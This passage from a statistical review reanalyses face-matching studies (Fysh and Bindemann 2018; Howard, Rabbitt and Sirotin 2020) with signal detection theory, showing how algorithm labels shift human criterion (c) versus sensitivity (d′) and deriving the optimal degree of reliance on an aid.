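This gives an apparent d′ of d′ − (b − a). With cut-offs at −δ and +δ, b − a is 2δ, so the apparent d′ is d′ + 2δ for right labels and d′ − 2δ for wrong ones. The apparent criterion is (a + b)/2 for both, however strongly the person follows the labels.

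Sorting pairs by whether the label was correct can also make a change in d′ appear as a change in c. Suppose that a label did affect Emil's perception, giving him a d′ of 2.0 on pairs labelled "same" and 1.2 on pairs labelled "different", with c still at −0.5 and +0.5. Sorted by correctness, his c would be −0.2 on correctly labelled pairs and +0.2 on wrongly labelled ones. In general, the difference in c between wrongly and correctly labelled pairs is half the difference in d′ between the two labels.

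*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares c when the aid was correct, when it was incorrect and when there was no aid. The criterion was highest without the aid and lowest when the aid was correct. If a correct aid marked some images and cleared others, as correct face labels do, neither aided value measures how far a mark moved the cut-off.

A reader can undo this sorting if a paper reports hit and false alarm rates for both rightly and wrongly labelled pairs. The hit rate for rightly labelled pairs and the false alarm rate for wrongly labelled pairs both come from pairs labelled "same", so together they give d′ and c for that label. The other two rates give d′ and c for the label "different".

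### What pooling hides

Pooled d′ answers a different question, namely how well the person and the algorithm perform together. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out the calculation. If the algorithm labels a share h of match pairs and a share f of mismatch pairs "same", the pooled rates for someone with Emil's cut-offs are

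H = h × Φ(d′/2 + δ) + (1 − h) × Φ(d′/2 − δ)

F = f × Φ(−d′/2 + δ) + (1 − f) × Φ(−d′/2 − δ)

With the 93% accurate algorithm, Emil's pooled d′ rises from 1.6 to 2.4 because his answers now draw on the algorithm's accuracy, although he is no better at telling faces apart himself. With an algorithm that is right half the time, his pooled d′ falls to 1.4 because uninformative labels move his cut-off back and forth, and pooling across two cut-offs lowers d′, as it did with Ana and Ben. At about 60% accuracy, the gain and the loss cancel out. An experiment with such an algorithm would show no effect of labels on pooled d′ or pooled c, although Emil's criterion shift would still be 1.0.

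Emil's pooled c stays at 0 only because the example is symmetrical. It shifts if the algorithm gives one label too often. Suppose the algorithm labels 99% of match pairs and 30% of mismatch pairs "same", which makes it right on about 85% of a balanced set. His pooled c is then −0.19, although δ is the same. Something similar probably happened in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, where the aid was 85% reliable and most of its errors were false alarms. The screeners' overall criterion became more liberal, meaning they became readier to report a target.

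Pooled c can also move when the viewer already favors one response. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others received pre-generated GPT-4 advice that was 70% accurate. The baseline c was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to report a theme. A plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, and its c did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

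Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations make people accept less evidence. That may be right, but part of the change could come from pooling cases with "yes" and "no" recommendations. Suppose someone with a c of 1.16 and a d′ of 1 moves the cut-off by 0.5 in the direction of the advice. This person already answers "yes" so rarely that a stricter cut-off removes hardly any "yes" answers, while a more lenient one adds many. With advice that is 70% accurate, pooled c falls to 1.04, even though the person follows "yes" and "no" equally. Sorting the cases by recommendation would show how much of the observed change pooling doesn't explain. The estimates would be rough, since each participant judged only ten cases in training and ten in the test.

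### How far a viewer should follow

Emil's δ of 0.5 might be too large or too small. To find the best value, we assume that match and mismatch pairs are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the algorithm has the same accuracy, p, on both kinds of pair. We also assume that the algorithm's errors are independent of Emil's, meaning that among pairs of the same kind, those it gets wrong look no different to him from those it gets right.

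When the label reads "same", the odds that the pair is a match pair are p to 1 − p. Emil also has his own impression of similarity, x. The heights of the two curves at x show how much more often a match pair produces that impression than a mismatch pair does, and for normal curves with equal spread this ratio is e^(d′x). Because the errors are independent, he can multiply the two:

odds of a match pair = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

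He should answer "same" whenever the odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms, this means whenever x is greater than −ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′. The label "different" gives the same expression with the opposite sign, so the best shift is

δ* = ln[p/(1 − p)] / d′

The supplement to *Leaving money on the table* derives the same cut-offs from a general rule for the best criterion. If mismatch pairs are rare, or one kind of error is worse than the other, the best cut-offs both shift in the same direction but stay 2δ* apart.

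The formula depends on two things, the accuracy of the algorithm and the viewer's own ability. For Emil it gives these values:

| Algorithm's accuracy | δ* | Emil's score with δ = 0.5 | Emil's score with δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| 55% | 0.13 | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| 70% | 0.53 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 93% | 1.62 | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| 97.6% | 2.32 | 89.6% | 97.7% |

Carragher and Hancock used simulated systems with accuracies of 55%, 93% and 97.6%. A δ of 0.5 is almost exactly right for an algorithm that is 70% accurate. It is too large for the 55% accurate algorithm, and Emil would do better to ignore that algorithm's labels. It is far too small for the 93% accurate algorithm. He overrules so many correct labels that he scores below the algorithm alone, and he would need a δ of about 1.1 just to equal it.

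A criterion shift is therefore not an error in itself. A person whose δ is greater than δ* shows automation bias, which researchers often call *misuse*. A person whose δ is smaller than δ* under-uses the algorithm, which they often call *disuse*. Telling the two apart requires knowing p and the person's unaided d′, so an experiment that doesn't measure unaided performance can establish that people follow labels but not that they follow them too much.

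The same δ can also be too large for one person and too small for another. With the 70% accurate algorithm, someone with a d′ of 0.8 should shift by 1.06 and someone with a d′ of 2.4 by only 0.35. If both shift by 0.5, the first person is under-using the label and the second is showing automation bias. People therefore need to know how good their own judgement is. In work on recognition memory, Selmeczy (2012) points out that people who can't monitor the quality of their own evidence will tend to overreact or underreact to outside cues.

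*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating advice-taking as a separate detection task. Accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, so a negative c here means a general readiness to accept advice, not a bias towards "same". Accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. For example, if Emil and the 93% accurate algorithm judged every pair independently, the algorithm would be right in 78% of their disagreements. The 55% accurate algorithm would be right in only 25% of its disagreements with him.

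Even a person who makes the best possible use of an accurate algorithm will do badly on the pairs it labels wrongly. If Emil used the optimal δ* of 1.62, his apparent d′ would be 4.8 on correctly labelled pairs and −1.6 on wrongly labelled ones, and he would correct only about a fifth of the algorithm's mistakes. Poor performance on wrongly labelled pairs therefore doesn't prove automation bias, because someone who overruled more of the wrong labels would also have to overrule more of the correct ones, which are thirteen times as common.

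### When person and algorithm make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for real algorithms. Carragher and Hancock point out that mistakes occur on the pairs that are hardest for the algorithms, and many of these pairs probably look misleading to people too.

Errors that a person and an algorithm share can look like an effect of the label. Suppose Emil ignores the labels of the 93% accurate algorithm, but his impression of similarity has a correlation of 0.5 with the algorithm's score, both among match pairs and among mismatch pairs. The few mismatch pairs labelled "same" are mostly lookalikes, and he answers "same" to 57% of them, compared with 21% of all mismatch pairs. When his answers are sorted by label, his d′ appears to be about 0.7 under both labels, and his c appears to be −0.54 for "same" and +0.54 for "different". These values would suggest a larger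 criterion shift than in the original example and a large drop in sensitivity, but the labels caused neither. Sorting by whether the label is correct is also misleading, since it gives a d′ of 1.8 for correctly labelled pairs and −0.4 for incorrectly labelled ones.

Sorting answers by label separates a change in d′ from a change in c only if pairs with different labels would have looked equally similar without the labels. Showing the same pairs under opposite labels ensures this. When the labels come from a real algorithm, the next best method is to have other people judge the same pairs without seeing the labels, sort their answers by the labels the pairs would have had, and use the results as the baseline.

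Shared errors also change how far a viewer should follow the label. When the algorithm is much more accurate than the viewer, his own impression becomes largely redundant, and he should follow the label more than he would if their errors were independent. If a pair looks unalike to Emil, the algorithm probably rated it somewhat unalike too, but still labelled it "same". With the correlation of 0.5, he would do best to copy practically every label. When the viewer is much more accurate than the algorithm, the label mostly repeats errors and successes already in his own impression, and he can ignore it with little loss of accuracy.

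### Tests with dots, numbers and factory parts

Most direct tests of the contingent-criterion model use simpler material than faces. Bartlett and McCarley showed people squares filled with blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the more common colour. The participants, about 40 in each of three experiments, judged 100 squares alone and 100 with a simulated aid. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each answer whether it was correct. The simulation chose the aid's errors at random, regardless of how each square looked, so the errors were independent and δ* is a fair benchmark.

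The aid raised pooled d′ by 0.54 on average. With the best possible cut-offs, it would have been another 0.69 higher. Fitting the contingent-criterion model to the answers showed where the rest had gone. The participants' average cut-offs were at −0.54 and +0.60, when the best positions were −1.19 and +1.19. They had moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, and most would have done better simply to copy the aid. Bartlett and McCarley connect this with "sluggish beta", a general tendency to adjust one's criterion too little when the frequency of signals or the payoffs change. (β is another measure of leaning.)

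In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants could have trusted the aid more when the number was high, but they did no better than those who saw only the verdict. Points for correct answers made little difference either. A later study by Bartlett and McCarley, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found that changing how the aid presented its judgements did not affect how much participants depended on it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the under-use of an aid in a more realistic setting.

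In the formula, δ* is largest when the aid is very accurate or the person's own d′ is low. If people shift their cut-off by about the same amount whatever the aid, their performance should fall furthest below the optimum in those two cases. *Leaving money on the table* tested both predictions with 127 people, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance was below the optimum throughout, and furthest below it with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task.

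At the other extreme, people can look efficient because they have little to gain from the aid. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, used aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's discrimination. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), reports that aided performance came closer to the optimum as the aid got worse, but only because ignoring a nearly useless aid is the best strategy.

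Over-use is harder to demonstrate. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort intact products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half used an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half used one that was right 70% of the time. Each student first worked alone, so Wiczorek and Meyer could measure separately how far the cut-off moved after a red cue and after a green one. These two distances add up to the criterion shift. Students under-used the better aid, but less so when they received feedback after each decision. They also followed the worse aid, even with feedback.

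Wiczorek and Meyer call the second finding misuse because they hold that people should work manually when they are more sensitive than the system. But the formula for δ* doesn't support that principle. Wiczorek and Meyer designed the task for a human d′ of about 1.68, and for such a person the best shift is 1.3 with the better aid and 0.5 with the worse one. A shift of 0.5 with the worse aid would raise the person's score from 80% to about 83%, so the students misused that aid only if they shifted by more than 0.5.

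It is less certain that people move a cut-off than that they under-use good aids. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an aid will produce a different c after each of the aid's verdicts. For example, a person might copy the aid on some trials and ignore it on the rest. A model of this strategy, *discrete deference*, fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data as well as the contingent-criterion model did. They preferred the contingent-criterion model because the deference model fitted only on the assumption that people's rates of copying were spread evenly from never to always, which they found implausible.

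Their results also show that pooled d′ can be a misleading guide to strategy. Of the seven fixed strategies they compared, copying the aid on a random 93% of trials, to match its reliability, came closest to the observed d′. But that strategy would produce cut-offs about 1.4 more extreme after each verdict than the participants' were. This difference was visible only when c was calculated separately for each of the aid's verdicts.

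Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared the two accounts again in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, using a task with numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between shifting their cut-off and deferring to the aid.

If the same is true of face matching, d′ calculated separately for each label needs careful interpretation even when the errors are independent. Suppose that Emil copies the label on 30% of pairs and judges the others alone, with his cut-off in the middle. On pairs labelled "same", his hit rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.788 = 0.852 and his false alarm rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.212 = 0.448. This gives a c of −0.46, close to the value in the original example, but a d′ of 1.17 instead of 1.6. His d′ is lower because he ignores the faces when he copies,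 not because the label makes them harder to tell apart. One way to distinguish copying from a moving cut-off is to look at when people overrule the label. Someone who moves a cut-off will overrule it mainly when the faces look very alike or very different, whereas someone who copies on random trials will overrule obvious errors no more readily than doubtful ones.

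## Fysh and Bindemann, 2018: accuracy on rightly and wrongly labelled pairs

Staff who supervise electronic passport gates are supposed to overrule the software when it rejects a rightful holder or accepts an impostor. To do this, they must be able to judge the faces independently of the verdict on their screen. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, appear to have been the first to test whether people can. Earlier research had found that words shown next to a face can disrupt the processing of its identity, but also that faces hold attention better than most other things, so a small label might make little difference.

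Each of the three experiments tested a new group of 30 undergraduates at the University of Kent. They judged 210 pairs of photographs, 195 match pairs and only 15 mismatch pairs. In each pair, one photograph was a studio portrait and the other came from the university's student ID records, with whatever pose, lighting and expression the student had chosen. For the mismatch pairs, the researchers picked people with similar hair colour, face shape and eyebrows.

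A coloured label in the bottom right corner read "same" (green), "different" (red) or "unresolved" (yellow). The researchers assigned these labels themselves instead of using an algorithm. They made 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% "unresolved", to imitate the cases that a gate passes on to its operator. Excluding the "unresolved" labels, 75% were therefore right, for both match and mismatch pairs. The researchers also rotated the labels across 15 versions of the test, so a pair labelled rightly for some students was labelled wrongly for others. Wrong labels were therefore not concentrated on the hardest pairs, whereas a real algorithm's are.

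### Labels to ignore, to check and to trust

In Experiment 1, the students were told that most labels were right but some were wrong, and that they should ignore the labels. In Experiment 2, they received the same information but were told to check each pair carefully before answering. Experiment 3 kept this instruction and gave the students reasons to trust the labels. It had three blocks of 70 pairs, and wrong labels appeared only in the last. In the first block, the screen showed after each answer whether it was correct.

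The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, match pairs | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Experiment 1, mismatch pairs | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, match pairs | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Experiment 2, mismatch pairs | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| Experiment 3, last block, match pairs | 94% | 85% | 62% |
| Experiment 3, last block, mismatch pairs | 70% | 37% | 23% |

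The figures for Experiment 3 come from the doctoral thesis in which the work first appeared, *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh, 2017). They imply that accuracy was 32 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on match pairs, and 47 points lower on mismatch pairs. But the discussions in both the thesis and the article give these differences as 25 and 39 points. The size of the effect in this experiment is therefore uncertain, though it is large either way.

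Even students who were trying to ignore the labels were significantly more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones. In Experiment 2, wrong labels reduced accuracy more on mismatch pairs than on match pairs, and Fysh and Bindemann conclude that gate operators are more likely to miss an impostor the gate has accepted than a rightful holder it has rejected. The last block of Experiment 3 showed no significant difference of this kind.

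Accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was significantly lower in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 1, with Experiment 2 in between and not clearly different from either. The students did not simply follow the labels in any of the experiments. They overruled many of the correct labels too, although copying every label would have given 100% accuracy on the rightly labelled pairs.

### d′ and c, sorted two ways

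The article leaves d′ and c to an online supplement, but the thesis gives both for Experiments 2 and 3. It also gives them for an experiment that the article omits, in which the first block had no wrong labels but there was no feedback. Fysh sorted the pairs by correctness (c is in brackets):

| | Rightly labelled | "Unresolved" | Wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 1.73 (−0.25) | 1.36 (−0.09) | 0.41 (−0.31) |
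| Thesis only, last two blocks | 1.68 (−0.39) | 1.03 (−0.18) | 0.11 (−0.39) |
| Experiment 3, last block | 1.95 (−0.60) | 0.68 (−0.78) | −0.26 (−0.75) |

When pairs are sorted by whether their labels are correct, wrong labels appear to eliminate sensitivity and barely change the criterion. A criterion that shifts with the label produces the same pattern, so it is better to sort the pairs by label.

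The printed values for Experiment 2 are enough to calculate d′ and c for the pairs labelled "same". Since z(H) is d′/2 − c and z(F) is −d′/2 − c, the rightly labelled pairs have a z(H) of 1.115 and a z(F) of −0.615, and the wrongly labelled pairs have a z(H) of 0.515 and a z(F) of 0.105. The pairs labelled "same" are the rightly labelled match pairs and the wrongly labelled mismatch pairs, so their d′ is 1.115 − 0.105, or 1.01, and their c is −0.61. These steps only add and subtract, so they work for averages over people as well as for one person. For Experiment 1, the calculation has to use the average percentages instead.

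| | Labelled "same" | Labelled "different" | Criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1.16 (−0.30) | 1.08 (−0.04) | 0.26 |
| Experiment 2 | 1.01 (−0.61) | 1.13 (+0.05) | 0.66 |
| Thesis only, last two blocks | 0.90 (−0.78) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.78 |
| Experiment 3, last block | 0.70 (−1.23) | 1.00 (−0.12) | 1.11 |

Sensitivity (d′) no longer collapses. Within each experiment, d′ is similar under the two labels, but the criterion (c) changes, and it changes more when the students had better reason to trust the labels.

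These numbers are rough because each student saw only three mismatch pairs with a wrong label over the whole test, and only one in the last block of Experiment 3. The usual corrections distort a false alarm rate based on one pair. The 1/(2N) rule turns both 0 and 1 into 0.5, while the log-linear rule turns them into 0.25 and 0.75. Starting from the group percentages avoids the corrections and gives similar results, with shifts of 0.60 in Experiment 2 and 1.26 in Experiment 3. Even so, the difference in d′ between the two labels in Experiment 3 has a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gap between 0.70 and 1.00 is weak evidence of a real difference.

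In Experiment 3, students also leaned heavily towards "same" on "unresolved" pairs, even though the label gave them no answer. On these pairs, c was −0.81 in the first block and −0.78 in the last, compared with −0.15 and −0.09 in Experiment 2, which had no feedback. The feedback probably caused this bias, since it would have taught students that 13 out of 14 pairs matched.

Students caught 23% of mismatch pairs when the label read "same" and only 37% when it read "unresolved". Most of the mismatches they missed under the "same" label would probably have been missed without a misleading label.

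### Do labels draw attention away from the faces?

Fysh and Bindemann suggest that the students made errors in that last block because they had come to trust the labels and may have been attending to them instead of using the information in the faces. Faces normally attract attention, but earlier work by Bindemann and others found that people can direct their attention to other objects when that helps with the task.

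In signal detection terms, this is a claim about d′. Someone who looks at the faces less gets a noisier impression of how similar they are, so the match and mismatch curves overlap more and d′ falls. It should fall under both labels, whether they are right or wrong, because a viewer who looks at the label instead of the faces can't tell whether it is right. When the label is right, accuracy doesn't reveal the drop, because viewers who follow the label answer correctly.

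The thesis contains a milder version, in which people look mainly at the faces and use the label when they are unsure. This would be hard to distinguish from a moved cut-off, because the label would decide only the doubtful pairs.

The article's argument rests on comparing right and wrong labels, but this comparison cannot test the stronger version. When pairs are sorted by whether their label is right, the difference in apparent d′ is twice the criterion shift, whatever the true d′. Inattention that lowered d′ equally under both labels would therefore not change this difference.

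Looking only at wrongly labelled pairs doesn't help either. Take Emil, whose unaided d′ is 1.6, and suppose that with labels one of two things happens:

| What the label does | d′ | δ | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the cut-off a long way | 1.6 | 0.9 | 96% | 46% |
| Moves it less, but also distracts from the faces | 0.8 | 0.5 | 82% | 46% |

Wrong labels harm accuracy equally in both cases. Accuracy with right labels differs, but that difference alone doesn't show that attention was lost, because the bottom row fits equally well for a viewer who had a d′ of 0.8 all along and paid full attention to every pair. Showing a loss of attention requires knowing how well the same viewer does without labels.

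The "unresolved" pairs come closest to such a comparison. Students had to glance at the corner to learn that a pair was unresolved, but after that they had only the faces to judge by. If a verdict draws attention away from the faces, d′ should be lower on pairs with a verdict than on unresolved pairs. Averaged over the labels "same" and "different", d′ was lower in Experiment 2 (1.07 against 1.36) and in the thesis-only experiment (0.90 against 1.03). But it was higher in Experiment 1 (1.12 against 1.04) and in the last block of Experiment 3 (0.85 against 0.68), the block the suggestion was meant to explain. With so few mismatch pairs, none of these differences is large enough to prove anything, and a moderate loss of attention could easily go unnoticed.

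The one pattern in the suggestion's favour is that d′ on pairs with a verdict fell from 1.12 in Experiment 1 to 0.85 in the last block of Experiment 3. But it fell at least as much on "unresolved" pairs, which had no verdict to copy. The two experiments also tested different students, and the Experiment 3 figure covers only the end of a long session. Part of the fall may even be an artefact of the students' lean towards "same". If match pairs vary more in similarity than mismatch pairs do, with an ROC slope of about 0.8, a lean of that size would lower d′ by about 0.1 without any change in what people perceived.

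Response times are not decisive either. In Experiment 2, correct answers to match pairs took 3.2 seconds on average with a right label, 4.2 with "unresolved" and 5.1 with a wrong label, but the differences between labels were not statistically significant. Quick answers to rightly labelled pairs could mean that students barely looked at the faces, or that a viewer whose cut-off has moved needs less evidence to agree with the label. The averages also include only correct answers, so they leave out every wrongly labelled pair on which a student followed the label. Inattention should show most clearly on those pairs.

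In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked some of their volunteers to judge the faces without any prior information, a comparison that Fysh and Bindemann (2018) did not include.

### What is missing without an unaided baseline

None of the students judged a set of pairs without labels. The "unresolved" pairs are an imperfect substitute because they were mixed in with the others. A student who had got used to relying on labels might have looked less carefully at every pair, and comparing the unresolved pairs with those that had a verdict would then show no loss of accuracy. Students may also have read something into the yellow label, such as that the pair was difficult.

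The thesis does report how a different group of participants performed without labels. In an earlier experiment with 200 match pairs and 20 mismatch pairs from the same database, they were right on 78% of match pairs and 64% of mismatch pairs. This implies a d′ of about 1.1, close to the values with labels in Experiments 1 and 2 and somewhat above those in Experiment 3. The comparison gives no sign that labels greatly reduce sensitivity, but it could not reveal a small reduction because the groups were different and were tested on different occasions.

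It is also unclear how much the labels helped. In Experiment 2, weighting the percentages by the number of pairs of each kind, students were right on 79% of pairs with a verdict and 74% of "unresolved" pairs. That looks like a gain of five points, if "unresolved" pairs are a fair guide to what the students would have done alone. (Answering "same" to everything would have scored 93%, which says more about the mix of pairs than about anybody's skill.)

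The missing baseline matters less for judging whether the students followed the labels too much. Later work, including *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cites the study as evidence that people are biased to follow an algorithm's decision. The students did follow the labels, but that alone does not show automation bias. With labels that are right 75% of the time and a d′ of 1.1, the formula for the best cut-offs gives a δ* of 1.0, and therefore a criterion shift of 2.0. The students shifted by 0.26 when told to ignore the labels, by 0.66 when told to check the pairs and by 1.11 when encouraged to trust the labels. On average they used the labels too little, like Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who judged coloured dots. The shift in Experiment 2 would have been too large only if the students' unaided d′ were above 3.3, which is out of the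 question on this test.

The average shift can't show whether each student shifted by the right amount, though. In Experiment 3 it was too large for a student with an unaided d′ of 2.5 and far too small for one with a d′ of 0.8. Telling such students apart would have required each to judge many mismatch pairs unaided.

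## Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020: the same pairs under opposite labels

Howard and colleagues tested whether labels draw attention away from the faces, as Fysh and Bindemann had suggested, or only change people's readiness to answer "same". They compared volunteers who saw labels with volunteers who judged the same pairs without any.

The 376 paid volunteers came from the local area in Maryland. In May 2019, they each spent a session trying out biometric equipment and filled in a paper survey at the end, with one pair of faces per page and no time limit. They rated each pair from −3 ("absolutely certain these are different people") to 3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person"), with 0 for "not sure".

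Half of the 12 test pairs were match pairs. Howard and colleagues took some of the 12 from the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, using a commercial algorithm's similarity scores to find its hardest pairs. They added pairs of African-American faces from another database, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from groups they have less experience with. Two more pairs showed celebrities and served as a check. The researchers dropped 33 volunteers who got these wrong, which left 343.

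One group of 120 participants saw no labels. Another 120 were told that a person had already reviewed each pair, and 103 were told that a computer had. Every page these two groups saw carried a label, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. No person or computer had produced the labels. The researchers had printed two versions of each survey, and a pair labelled "same" in one was labelled "different" in the other. Within each labelled group, half got one version and half got the other.

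### What swapping the labels achieves

Over the two versions, each pair has one right label and one wrong one. The labels are therefore right exactly half the time and say nothing about whether a pair matches. In the formula for the best cut-offs, an accuracy of 50% gives a δ* of 0, so any criterion shift at all is more than the labels deserve. (The volunteers had no way of knowing this, since they got no feedback.)

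The swap also makes it valid to compare answers by label, because the same 12 pairs appear under both labels. Any difference in the answers is due to either the labels or chance.

Fysh and Bindemann rotated their labels in a similar way, but only one pair in 14 was a mismatch. In each of their experiments without feedback, the false alarm rate for wrongly labelled mismatch pairs was calculated from 90 answers by 30 students. Howard and colleagues had about 670 answers to mismatch pairs under each label.

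### d′ and c for each label

To get hit and false alarm rates from the ratings, Howard and colleagues counted 1, 2 and 3 as "same" and everything else, including "not sure", as "different". The results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Label | H | F | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) |
| "same" | 0.72 | 0.25 | 73% | 1.24 (1.09 to 1.38) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
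| "different" | 0.66 | 0.17 | 75% | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.53) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) |

A reader can check d′ and c from the two rates. For the label "same", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.05. The other rows are also within 0.02 of the published values, and rounding the rates would produce differences of that size.

The percentage of correct answers barely changes, and a statistical test found no effect of the label on it. The same test found clear effects on H (p = 0.01) and F (p = 0.0002). As with Ben and the faulty system, the extra false alarms under the "same" label nearly cancel out the extra hits.

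The criterion shift is 0.27 − 0.05, or 0.22. The intervals for the two labels don't overlap, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small, and close to the 0.26 implied by Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, in which students were told to ignore the labels. With a d′ of 1.39, this shift lowers overall accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point when the labels are uninformative.

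It is less certain that each label moved the criterion from its value without labels. The criterion c fell by an estimated 0.11 under "same" and rose by an estimated 0.11 under "different", but the approximate intervals for the sizes of these changes both just include zero (−0.01 to 0.23 and −0.02 to 0.24). The data show that the two labels had different effects, but not whether one label caused most of the difference.

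### The same answers sorted by correctness

If Howard and colleagues had sorted the pairs by whether the label was right, as Fysh had done in his thesis, H for rightly labelled pairs would come from the second row of the table and F from the third. For wrongly labelled pairs, H would come from the third row and F from the second.

| | H | F | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly labelled | 0.72 | 0.17 | 77.5% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
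| Wrongly labelled | 0.66 | 0.25 | 70.5% | 1.09 | 0.13 |

The volunteers and their answers are the same as before, but now d′ seems to drop by 0.45 and c hardly moves. Anyone who saw only this table would conclude that wrong labels make people worse at telling faces apart without changing their response bias. With this sorting, the drop in d′ has to be twice the earlier criterion shift.

The d′ of the group without labels, 1.39, falls between the two values. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also sorted its data by whether the aid was right and found the same ordering, with d′ highest when the aid was right, lower without an aid and lowest when the aid was wrong. A shift in the cut-off can produce this ordering by itself, so the ordering is not evidence that an aid changes what people can see.

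### Did the labels leave d′ unchanged?

Howard and colleagues conclude that labels did not reduce the volunteers' ability to discriminate faces. They argue that d′ should have fallen if labels drew attention away from the faces, but the intervals for d′ in the three conditions overlap.

Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two values are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common statistical mistakes, gives an example in which the intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. They overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. When intervals overlap, one therefore has to look at the difference itself. The conclusion about c is still sound, because if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

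The published intervals are enough for a rough calculation. An interval of 1.24 to 1.55 is 0.31 wide, and dividing by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.079 for the group without labels. The same step gives 0.074 for the label "same". Different people provided the two estimates, so

standard error of the difference = √(0.079² + 0.074²) = 0.108

The drop in d′ from no label to "same" is 1.39 − 1.24 = 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.36. The interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of a quarter of the volunteers' sensitivity. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns against treating an interval that contains zero as proof of no effect.

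A label that distracts people should do so whichever verdict it shows, so the fairest test of the attention hypothesis compares d′ in the group without labels to the average d′ under the two labels. That average is 1.31, only 0.08 lower than without labels. The interval for this drop runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, though the exact limits depend on how strongly each person's answers under the two labels are correlated. A drop of 0.3 would take an unbiased viewer from 76% correct to 71%.

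The experiment therefore rules out a loss as large as the one in the earlier example of a distracting label, where Emil's d′ fell by half, because a loss of that size is far outside the interval. It doesn't rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

Excluding participants could have hidden a small drop. Howard and colleagues excluded 25 of the 248 people in the labelled groups for errors on the celebrity pairs, but only 8 of the 128 in the group without labels. This difference could easily be due to chance. But if the excluded people were careless or poor at matching faces, excluding a larger share of the labelled groups would have made those groups look slightly better than they were.

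### The ROC curves

Because the seven-point scale has six possible cut-offs, Howard and colleagues could also draw an ROC curve for each condition and calculate Az, the area under the curve. The three values of Az differed by less than 0.02, and the points from all three conditions fell along the same curve.

This is better evidence than the d′ values at one cut-off, because Az describes the whole ROC curve. As Dana's ratings showed, d′ can change with the cut-off alone if match pairs vary more in similarity than mismatch pairs do. With an ROC slope of 0.8, a criterion shift of 0.22 would lower d′ by about 0.05 under "same" relative to "different", which is about a third of the observed difference of 0.14.

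The ROC result is still an estimate from the same volunteers. A difference of 0.02 is larger than it sounds, because at this level of performance it corresponds to a change of about 0.11 in da, the version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads. The result makes a large loss of sensitivity even less plausible, but it doesn't show that there was no loss.

The paper reverses the horizontal direction of movement along the curve. It describes the label "same" as moving points "leftward and upward" and the label "different" as moving them rightward and downward. In fact, "same" raised both the hit rate (the vertical axis) and the false alarm rate (the horizontal axis), so it moved points up and to the right, and "different" moved them down and to the left. The wording is evidently a slip, because a move left and up would mean more hits and fewer false alarms, a gain in sensitivity that neither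 the paper's table nor its conclusion supports.

### Which version of the attention hypothesis?

Fysh and Bindemann's suggestion was narrower than the one this experiment tests, because it concerned only students who had come to trust the labels. Howard and colleagues gave their volunteers no reason to trust the labels, which were right half the time and which nobody confirmed. Most people took up to 15 minutes over 14 pairs, which is plenty of time to read a label and then study the faces.

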